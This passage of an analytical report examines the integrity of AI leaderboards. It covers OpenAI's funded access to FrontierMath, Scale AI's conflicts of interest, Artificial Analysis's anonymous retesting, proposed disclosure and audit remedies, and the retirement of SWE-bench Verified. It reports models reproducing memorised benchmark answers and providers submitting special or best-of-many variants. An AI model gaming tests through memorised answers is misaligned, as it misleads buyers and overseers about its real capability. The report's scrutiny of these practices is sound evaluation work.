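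Artificial Analysis ranks models that have no public API, though it labels them on its charts. Arena's rules would exclude a model that its visitors could not use. Early scores are useful to people who want to know what laboratories can do, but they also allow a provider to advertise a rank before customers can try the model or outsiders can repeat even the public tests.

### The company's customers and safeguards

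According to its founders, Artificial Analysis makes money mainly by selling large businesses subscriptions to its reports on choosing and running AI, and by selling companies private tests built to their specifications. Cameron says some of those customers are "AI companies who have built things". Some ranked providers are therefore probably customers, as at Arena, but the company has not published a customer list or said how much of its revenue comes from ranked providers. Its website names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta among the organisations that cite its work, which does not mean that they pay for it.

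Its early funding came from AI Grant, a programme run by the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross.

The founders say that nobody pays to appear on the public site and nobody can buy a better result. Their most specific safeguard is that Artificial Analysis repeats its tests anonymously, through accounts that do not use its own web domain. This addresses the problem that Llama 4 Maverick exposed on Arena, where the tested version differed from the released one. Hill-Smith says the laboratories know about the policy and have never objected, because each wants assurance that its rivals are not cheating.

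This is a good check on a model that anyone can buy. It cannot work for one like Gemini 4 Carbon until the public gets access, and it would not reveal routing that applies to every customer. The founders did not say how often they make these checks or whether a model has ever failed one.

Hidden questions can still be exposed, because the company normally has to send them to the provider's computers to test a closed model. The provider doesn't receive the answers, but only its own rules or an agreement would stop it from keeping the questions.

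No outside auditor appears to have examined the anonymous purchases, the private contracts or the handling of hidden tests. Outsiders can rerun the four public tests, which make up 40% of the index. A rough comparison already exists for one of them, Terminal-Bench-Science. Artificial Analysis' scores for Kimi, Opus and GPT-6 Astra were each 4 to 5 points below the ones Moonshot published, and the three models ranked in the same order.

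## Test owners with a stake in the results: FrontierMath and Scale AI

Hidden test questions are hard to train on, but readers have to trust whoever owns them. Trusting the owner is harder when it makes one of the ranked models or does business with the models' developers.

Critics have raised concerns about conflicts of interest in Epoch AI's mathematics test, FrontierMath, and Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards. In both cases, whether someone had an interest in the scores is a separate question from whether any score was wrong.

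### How OpenAI's role in FrontierMath came out

Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, announced FrontierMath in November 2024, when leading models solved less than 2% of the problems. The first four versions of its paper didn't mention OpenAI. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved just over 25%. The same day, Epoch added a line to the paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark".

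Epoch still had not disclosed that OpenAI could see the problems. In January 2025 a contractor on the project complained about this on the forum LessWrong, in a post called *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Epoch had told contributors to keep their problems out of email and off online writing and coding services, and the contractor believed most of them assumed that only Epoch would ever have the answers. The Decoder reported that the contributors' non-disclosure agreements covered only the problems.

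Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in a reply to the post, and Fortune (2025) reported the apology on 21 January. Besiroglu said that the contract had barred Epoch from revealing the funder or its access to the data, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms:

- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a held-out set of 50.
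- Epoch may test any company's models and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.
- Epoch also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November announcement and received permission before the o3 announcement.

In the apology, Besiroglu had described the held-out set as "unseen-by-OpenAI", but under these terms OpenAI was due to receive the problem statements. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote that January that Epoch was still developing the set and had not yet verified the 25% score, though he personally believed the score was legitimate.

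The contract only partly excuses Epoch's silence towards the mathematicians. It allowed Epoch to tell them that an AI company was paying, even if it couldn't name the company. Epoch AI admits in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that it had disclosed the funding relationship only to contributors who asked.

### What OpenAI could have gained from access

Besiroglu said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. OpenAI said that it had not used them at all to guide the development of o1 or o3. Outsiders could not check either statement. They could not have checked compliance with a written agreement either, although breaking one would have carried more legal risk.

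Several commenters on the LessWrong post were more worried about repeated testing. A company with the answer key can score dozens of small experimental models and keep whichever design changes help, without training on any of the problems. A rival that gets one score from Epoch for each finished model can't do this.

Picking the highest-scoring of several equally good versions would not have been enough to produce o3's result. Suppose a company tested ten such versions, each with a true success rate of 10%, on 180 problems, the number OpenAI reportedly used. Each score would have a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, so the best of the ten would average about 13%, or less if the versions tended to solve the same problems. Repeated testing could still produce a larger gain if the developers used each result to adjust the next version.

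Branford and Kraft argue that the deal undermined the conditions for trustworthy benchmarking and that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". This is a fair criticism of the secrecy but too strong a judgement of the scores, since they cite no evidence that OpenAI misused its access. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer wrote of "the collapse of Frontier Math". That was premature, since laboratories were still competing on the benchmark in 2026.

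### Two scores for o3

On 18 April 2025, Epoch published its own result of about 10% for the released o3. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, points out that OpenAI had tested a pre-release version of the model in December, and that Epoch had since added problems to the test.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* states that Epoch had no part in OpenAI's evaluations, which may have used 180 problems, compared with 290 in Epoch's. OpenAI may also have given its models more computing time or better supporting software.

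The extra problems probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems is about 29 correct answers. If all 29 came from the original 180, the released o3 would have solved 16% of those, still well short of 25%. So differences in the model and computing time probably mattered too. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a separate reasoning test, also distinguishes December's "o3-preview" from the released model. On its test, o3-preview scored 76% with limited computing and 88% with the limits lifted.

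Nobody has shown that o3's 25% score was false, but it came from a model and settings that customers could not use, much like Meta's Arena score for Llama 4 Maverick. There appears to be no public result for either version of o3 on the held-out problems alone, which would have been the most direct check on whether OpenAI's access to FrontierMath problems affected its scores.

### Shared and held-out problems

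Epoch did publish that comparison for later OpenAI models, after adding Tier 4, a set of especially difficult problems, to the original Tiers 1–3. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the results for GPT-5.4 Pro.

| | Solved, of problems whose solutions OpenAI had | Solved, of held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

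Training on the solutions should have made the scores in the first column higher than the held-out scores. In Tiers 1–3, the first-column score is 10 points higher, but chance could easily produce a gap that size. In Tier 4, the held-out score is 30 points higher. Epoch says neither difference is statistically significant, although the Tier 4 difference is close, since a result at least as unlikely would occur by chance about 7% of the time. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, showed the same pattern. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of the eight problems GPT-5 Pro solved were held out.

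This is some evidence against large-scale memorisation, but the sets are too small to rule out a moderate benefit. The 95% interval for the difference in Tiers 1–3 runs from 5 points in favour of the held-out problems to 25 points in favour of the shared ones. The held-out problems may also have been harder or easier than the shared ones. Running the same comparison on a model from Anthropic or Google would help check this, because those companies had neither set of solutions.

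The held-out set in Tiers 1–3 is also a weaker safeguard than the one in Tier 4. OpenAI has the statements of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, so it could in principle work out the 53 solutions it lacks. It has seen neither the statements nor the solutions of the 20 held-out problems in Tier 4.

OpenAI did not always hold first place, despite its access. In mid-2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on Tier 4, compared with about 75% for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The lead was only about five problems out of 41, or 1.5 standard errors. By September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on Epoch's index of mathematical ability, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*.

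### Wrong scores with a different cause

Many FrontierMath scores turned out to be wrong because the problems or their recorded answers were faulty. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released the corrected version on 12 June. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

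If a third of the recorded answers had been wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 67%. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. The errors had been in the test for a year and a half, during which outside mathematicians could inspect only a dozen of its problems.

In January 2026, Epoch made a smaller correction after finding a marking fault in one Tier 4 problem and a faulty statement in another. The first fix added five correct answers and the second added two, each worth about 2 percentage points. All seven came from OpenAI models. Epoch regraded old answers to the first problem and reran the second on every model that had scored above 10%, so the procedure seems fair. But readers can't verify the result without seeing the problems, and Epoch didn't state whether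 OpenAI had access to those two.

The faulty answers could also help reveal memorisation, because a model that had learned the answer key would sometimes reproduce mistakes that it would not make by working out the mathematics. Epoch could count how often OpenAI's models matched wrong answers in the shared problems and compare that with rival models, but it does not seem to have published such a count.

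### FrontierMath's access and funding rules in 2026

OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the original test, but Epoch has used different rules for its newer mathematics benchmarks. In June 2025, Epoch conceded that the arrangement had "diminished confidence" in OpenAI's FrontierMath results, and promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks and offer AI companies equal access.

| Benchmark | Who can see the problems and check answers | OpenAI's role |
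|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | Epoch has everything; before the June 2026 revision, OpenAI had all the problems and 237 of 290 private solutions | Paid for the problems and owns them |
| Tier 4 | Epoch has everything; before the revision, OpenAI had 28 of 48 private problems, with solutions | Paid for the problems |
| Open Problems | The problems are public; anyone can buy the programs that check solutions | The only buyer at launch in July 2026 |
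| FrontierMath Erdős | The problems and code are public | Epoch's announcement mentions none, apart from its models taking the test |

Open Problems consists of questions that no mathematician had solved when Epoch chose them, so there is no answer key to leak. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Epoch owns the benchmark and sells access to the checking programs to help cover its costs. In *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI promises to grant this access uniformly and never exclusively. Even on these terms, a buyer can test its models more often than a company that doesn't pay.

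FrontierMath Erdős, launched in September 2026, has 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and a computer program checks each proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that in the first run, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and four other models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra many more attempts, with bigger budgets, and it solved three more. Epoch reported those attempts separately and left the official score at 3%, although counting every success would have given 7%. Readers can therefore see the extra attempts and what they added, which they can't do for private variants on Arena.

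Epoch has continued to work for AI companies. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists OpenAI as a partner in 2026 for the audit of FrontierMath's errors and for the Open Problems checking programs. It also lists Google DeepMind and xAI among the organisations whose systems Epoch has evaluated. It gives no amounts for these entries, though it does for most donations, including $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Epoch also invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor shares.

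Epoch's evaluation of xAI's Grok 4 is mild evidence that a paying company can get a bad result. xAI paid for the evaluation and provided computing credits, and Epoch published a score of 2% on Tier 4. Technical errors affected eight of the 48 problems, and Epoch generally counted those problems as failures under its rules.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that tests be held out under strict access controls and that evaluation be based outside the leading laboratories. They name Epoch among the organisations doing some of this work. FrontierMath was based outside the laboratories from the start, but that offered limited protection while one laboratory owned the questions.

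### Scale AI ranks companies that buy its data

Scale AI has a conflict of interest because its main business is paying people to write and grade training data, which it sells to some of the companies whose models it ranks on SEAL. Arena also has paying customers among the providers it ranks, but Scale is responsible for SEAL's questions and graders, while visitors to Arena choose the winners of its chat comparisons.

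Bansal and Maini describe several ways a test owner's financial stake could affect a score. The most obvious is deliberate favouritism, where a company designs a test around the strengths of a client's models. They suggest that evaluators publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" and separate the staff who serve clients from those who run the tests, as financial firms do.

A test owner with a stake in the results could bias them even if everyone acts in good faith. A company might unintentionally reuse similar tasks in its training data and its tests. The same pool of experts might also write model answers for a client and later grade the client's model. The experts would recognise and prefer answers that match their own idea of a good one, even without knowing which model wrote them.

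Maini also worked at DatologyAI, a company that curates training data, which gave him a possible commercial interest in the subject. That is one more reason to look closely at the experiment, though the argument doesn't depend on his having such an interest.

### A simulation of two data companies

Bansal and Maini tested the last possibility using language models instead of human experts. GPT-4o stood in for the experts at one data company, Alpha, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stood in for those at another, Beta. The two models had nearly equal Arena scores at the time.

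The two "companies", Alpha and Beta, each wrote answers to the same 10,000 instructions. The researchers trained one copy of a Mistral model on Alpha's answers (Model A) and another on Beta's (Model B). Both copies then answered 805 new questions, and each "company" judged the answers.

| Judge | Preferred Model A | Preferred Model B | A's simulated rating | B's simulated rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
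| Alpha (GPT-4o) | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) | 1003 | 996 |
| Beta (Claude) | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) | 959 | 1040 |

Model A would be 7 points ahead on Alpha's leaderboard but 81 points behind on Beta's. The gap between the judges is nearly 12 percentage points, far more than chance would produce with 803 votes each.

The paper reports a separate "self-bias" for each judge by dividing the extra votes it gave its own model by the total votes both judges gave that model:

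GPT-4o: (407 − 314) / (407 + 314) = 12.9%

Claude: (489 − 396) / (489 + 396) = 10.5%

These are one finding presented twice. Both differences are 93 votes, and they must be equal because each judge cast the same number of votes. The experiment shows that the judges disagree in the expected direction, but not which of them is biased. If the two models were equally good, GPT-4o would be almost unbiased and Claude would account for nearly all of the disagreement. If Model B deserved 61% of the votes, the reverse would be true. A third judge with no part in the training could have helped to distinguish between these cases.

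The effect is probably larger in the simulation than it would be for a real data company. Each Mistral copy was trained only on its own judge's answers, while a large laboratory trains on data from many suppliers. A single language model's preferences are also more consistent than those of a pool of human experts. But the simulation excluded shared questions and deliberate favouritism, either of which could make the bias worse.

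Bansal and Maini did not find this distortion at Scale, writing in a note to a diagram that they "don't see this effect in the current SEAL rankings". They establish a conflict of interest and a plausible way it could affect the rankings, but they do not identify any SEAL score as wrong.

### Meta's stake and Humanity's Last Exam

Scale's customers had included several rival laboratories, which gave it some reason not to favour any one of them. Its incentives changed in June 2025, when Meta, whose models Scale ranked, invested about $14.3 billion for a 49% stake without voting rights. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's new work on superintelligence but kept a seat on Scale's board. OpenAI then phased out its work with Scale.

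Meta's non-voting stake in Scale doesn't let it set SEAL's rules, but Meta gains if Scale does well, and Scale has an obvious reason to keep its largest investor happy. No public evidence shows that Scale raised a Meta model's score. An outsider could look for signs of favoritism by comparing how Meta's models ranked on SEAL and on similar independent tests, before and after the investment.

In July 2026 Meta faced an objection for citing Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions that Scale helped create. Branford and Kraft credit the test to Scale, the non-profit Center for AI Safety and a consortium of contributors. Meta's stake in Scale gives it no ownership of the Center.

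The timing also weakens the objection. The exam came out in January 2025, about five months before Meta invested in Scale, so Meta had no stake in the company when the questions were chosen. Most of the questions are public, and anyone can run them on a publicly available model, as Artificial Analysis does with a subset of 1,000. An inflated Meta score on this exam would be easier to expose than one on FrontierMath or SEAL, although any provider can train on the public answers.

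The creators also kept some questions private to detect that kind of training. Meta's connection to Scale matters more for these questions, because early access to them would defeat their purpose. Nothing public suggests that Meta had such access, or that the score it cited was wrong. Meta could reasonably mention its stake in Scale whenever it advertises a result on the exam.

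## How readers use rankings they distrust, and what operators could be required to publish

Disclosing a conflict of interest helps only readers who take the conflict into account. The few studies of how people use leaderboards suggest that many users already distrust the rankings, mostly for reasons other than conflicts of interest, and that some use them anyway.

### Eight researchers at a Canadian university

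Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer science researchers recruited through the University of Waterloo and personal referrals. Seven knew that companies can tune their models to fixed tests. All eight preferred voting leaderboards such as Arena, although five knew that people can rig the votes. Their reasons included that the prompts come from real users and that scores on fixed tests meant little to people outside language research. Seven relied mainly on colleagues' recommendations when choosing a model, and seven wanted leaderboards to show prices. Only one mentioned operators' conflicts of interest.

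The study's main conclusion is that all eight interviewees distrusted leaderboards but kept using them to narrow their choices. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's own counts. Five of the eight had barely heard of leaderboards before, and one said they had never checked a model ranking. A chart in the paper records scepticism in six interviews and the use of rankings as a filter in only three. Those who followed leaderboards probably did use them despite distrusting them, but there may have been only three or four such people.

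Even a random sample of eight people would leave wide margins of error. If all eight preferred voting leaderboards, the 95% interval for the true share would run from 63% to 100%. For a view held by only one of the eight, it would run from below 1% to 53%. This sample was not random, and a single researcher conducted and interpreted all the interviews. The preference for voting sites was also partly a first impression, since the interviewer showed participants a visual guide to both kinds. The study is good evidence that these attitudes exist, but not of how common they are. The other seven participants may also care about conflicts of interest but not have thought of them during the interview.

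### What buyers do with a ranking

Larger studies also suggest that people use rankings to shortlist models. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in research, industry and policy in the United States. A low score could stop an organisation from deploying a model, but a high score did not guarantee deployment. Academics mostly accepted public benchmarks as a measure of research progress, while people working on products or policy often found them inadequate and ran their own tests.

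Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, surveyed the heads of information technology at 100 companies. They report that companies increasingly use outside benchmarks as a first filter, much as they use the research firm Gartner's charts of software suppliers, and then run their own trials. Their example is Arena. Wang and colleagues work for Andreessen Horowitz, which had co-led Arena's first funding round the month before and also invests in OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*, so the firm had an interest in presenting Arena as a normal part of purchasing. But Hardy and colleagues, who had no such stake, found much the same pattern.

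If buyers use a ranking as a filter, an error does the most harm near the cut-off. A company that tries the top five models loses little if the operator has put them in the wrong order. But it may never try the sixth model, even if only luck separates that model from the fifth. *SOTA or Luck?* proposes that operators publish a range of ranks for each model, as Arena does, and also group models into tiers. A buyer could then try every model in the top tier.

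Sales data show how quickly buyers switch models, but not whether rankings make them switch. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. A leading model's share of revenue halved within twelve weeks, and newer models from rivals took about four fifths of the lost share. The researchers measured capability with test results from Artificial Analysis. But buyers who found a new model better in their own trials would have switched without seeing any ranking.

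Many buyers also don't choose the highest-scoring model. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that programmers on OpenRouter mostly used models near the top, while people buying translation or role-play used much weaker ones. Zhang and colleagues found a similar split for one leading model, whose share of programming work halved in nine weeks while its share of translation did not fall.

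To isolate the effect of a ranking, researchers would need cases where a model's published rank changed but the model stayed the same. Artificial Analysis creates such cases whenever it revises its index, but neither study uses them.

Evidence on how rankings affect investment is even weaker. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) attributes a one-day fall of $589 billion in Nvidia's market value in January 2025 to unverified benchmark claims by the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek had reported 79.8% on a mathematics exam where OpenAI's o1 scored 79.2%, a difference of less than a fifth of one problem. It had also reported spending under $6 million on training, which gave investors at least as much reason as the score did to worry about demand for Nvidia's chips. The score came from DeepSeek itself, not from a leaderboard. None of these studies measures how rankings affect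 press coverage.

### Five remedies compared

Researchers have proposed several rules for operators, and each deals with a different fault.

| Remedy | Fault it addresses | Fault it leaves | Adoption so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register every submission and publish all scores | Picking the best of several hidden variants | Selection on the provider's own computers | Hugging Face published submission requests for its first Open LLM Leaderboard; Arena keeps private scores secret |
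| Supervised testing | Training on the questions; submitting a special version | Poor questions; a supervisor with a stake in the result | A prototype, PeerBench |
| Commit-and-reveal records | Changing a score or question afterwards | Scores that were wrong from the start | Prototypes |
| List funders and customers | Hidden conflicts of interest | Any bias that the conflict causes | Epoch AI lists funders and some AI-company partners; Arena names investors but not customers |
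| Audit trail | Faulty or leaked questions | Hidden variants; conflicts of interest | OpenAI published audit findings for two coding tests, without labels for each task |

Registration is the simplest remedy for selective disclosure, and Singh and colleagues asked Arena for a version of it. The main risk is that providers would test unreleased models only in-house, where outsiders can't even count the variants. An operator could reduce that risk by publishing the variants' scores only after the provider has released its chosen model.

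Listing customers takes little effort, but contracts can forbid it, as OpenAI's contract with Epoch did at first. An operator would have to insist on disclosure before signing and might lose some business.

### Testing under supervision

*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes running AI tests more like school-leaving or bar exams. The questions would stay secret until the test, every model would run in the same sealed computing environment, and the supervisor would keep signed logs. Used questions would become public so anyone could check them.

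In their prototype, PeerBench, a contributor submits a test along with a program to score it. The platform sends the questions to all registered models, and at least three reviewers rate the test's quality from −1 to 2. The test then counts towards a model's score with the weight

w = max(0, 0.7 × q + 0.3 × min(2, r/100)),

where q is the average quality rating and r is the contributor's reputation. The platform later retires the test and publishes it with the models' answers.

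Wohnig and colleagues call this formula provisional, and it needs work. A test rated 0 from a contributor with a reputation of 200 gets a weight of 0.6, nearly as much as the 0.7 for a test rated 1 from a contributor with no reputation yet. Reviewers also gain standing by agreeing with one another, so a reviewer who is the only one to spot a real flaw may lose standing.

A more serious problem is that the models in the prototype run on the providers' own servers, so a provider could save the questions or, as Meta did on Arena with Llama 4 Maverick, connect a special version. Preventing this would require providers to hand over their models in some protected form, which many would probably refuse.

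The fairest method would be to write the questions before any of the models came out, test all the models at once and then discard the questions. But models tested in different rounds would then answer different questions, and someone would have to keep writing new ones. Wohnig and colleagues suggest that a neutral body, such as the US standards agency NIST or the industry consortium MLCommons, could host the tests, funded by submission fees and public money.

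### A sealed score, step by step

A commit-and-reveal record lets an operator prove that it fixed a score before learning something that might have influenced it. Pardasani and Singh's version is for judges who grade answers without knowing which model wrote them:

1. The judge receives an anonymous answer and gives it, say, 84 out of 100.
2. The judge adds a long random string, called a salt, to the score and runs both through a hash function. This produces a fixed-length code that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse.
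3. The judge posts the code on a public record with the time.
4. The operator reveals which model wrote the answer.
5. The judge publishes the score and the salt. Anyone can run them through the same function and check that the code matches.

If the judge now claimed to have given 90, the code would not match. Without the salt, anyone could compute the codes for all 101 possible whole-number scores and learn the score early.

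The record can't show that the judge was right, or that the judge didn't recognise the model from its style. A dated public page would be enough for the record if independent organisations kept copies, so it doesn't need the blockchain that Pardasani and Singh use.

Their evidence that judges need this protection is weak. They had seven AI models grade answers to 58 questions, with and without the name of the model that wrote each answer. Across their two main sets of results, 3 of 36 comparisons were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about two.

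The same method could be more useful against selective disclosure. Suppose Arena posted a code for each private variant's score when its test ended. If a provider tested 27 variants and released one, readers would see 26 codes whose scores were still secret, so they would know how many variants the provider had tried. This would work only if Arena recorded every test, and an outside auditor would have to check that it did.

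### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

The case for an audit trail rests largely on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test that OpenAI, itself a ranked provider, released and later disowned. In the original SWE-bench, a model gets a real bug report or feature request from an open-source project and writes a code change, which hidden software tests accept or reject. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (13 August 2024) presented a subset of 500 problems as more reliable. OpenAI selected them from 1,699 problems, each checked by three engineers.

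OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) gave two reasons for abandoning the benchmark. One was that its hidden tests often rejected correct work. At least six engineers had reviewed each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of these problems had serious faults. In one, the hidden tests required a specific function name that the task description never mentioned.

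That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full test. If all of them were impossible to solve fairly, a model that didn't cheat could score at most 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

The other reason was that models had been trained on the answers. OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible.

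The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive for wanting to retire the benchmark, since leaked questions can inflate its rivals' scores. That is possible, but OpenAI also published evidence against its own model, and the faults it described are specific enough to check.

OpenAI recommended Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and the Center for AI Safety also moved its public dashboard to the new test, as CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. On 8 July, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. The best model had passed 80.3% of the 731, so it must have passed at least a third of the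 broken ones. Some hidden tests were too lenient and accepted incomplete work, and memorised answers may have helped too. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test after catching models copying solutions from the projects' histories.

### No leaderboard without an audit trail

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. The trail would describe how people reviewed the questions, what they removed, any requirements hidden in the scoring, the checks for leaks and the remaining uncertainty. The operator would also publish a separate score for any part of the test that is cleaner than the rest.

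A second score that excludes faulty problems can separate models with the same overall score. Suppose two models each solve 400 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, but one solves 30 of the 82 faulty ones and the other solves 10. On the remaining 418 problems, the first scores 88.5% and the second 93.3%. Outsiders can't calculate this score for real models because, as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each problem.

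The trail should also record how the auditors chose which questions to check. OpenAI checked only problems that its own o3 often failed. A faulty problem that o3 passed and a rival failed would have stayed in the test, so scores on the "clean" part could favour o3. Checking a random sample as well would show how large this effect is.

Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' internal tests. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it advertised a score of 73.1% on its own coding test without describing the test's contents or giving any rival's score. Since abandoning SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI has promised to invest in more privately written tests. These are less likely to leak, but one of the ranked companies would then own the questions, as with FrontierMath.

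Publishing an audit trail for a secret test could leak questions, because describing a hidden requirement may reveal the answer. An operator can avoid this by publishing the details only after it retires the questions, as PeerBench does.

Small teams may also lack the staff to review tasks by hand. For SWE-Bench Pro, five engineers reviewed each of 286 suspect tasks, which made 1,430 reviews. If each review took half an hour, one person would need about 18 weeks to do them all. AI tools can do much of this work. OpenAI's agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks to be broken, while the engineers judged 249 to be broken.

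Large customers could give operators and providers a reason to bear these costs. Wang and colleagues found that companies already use checklists covering matters such as security and price when they buy AI models. A buyer could add the audit trail to its checklist and disregard any advertised score that lacks it.
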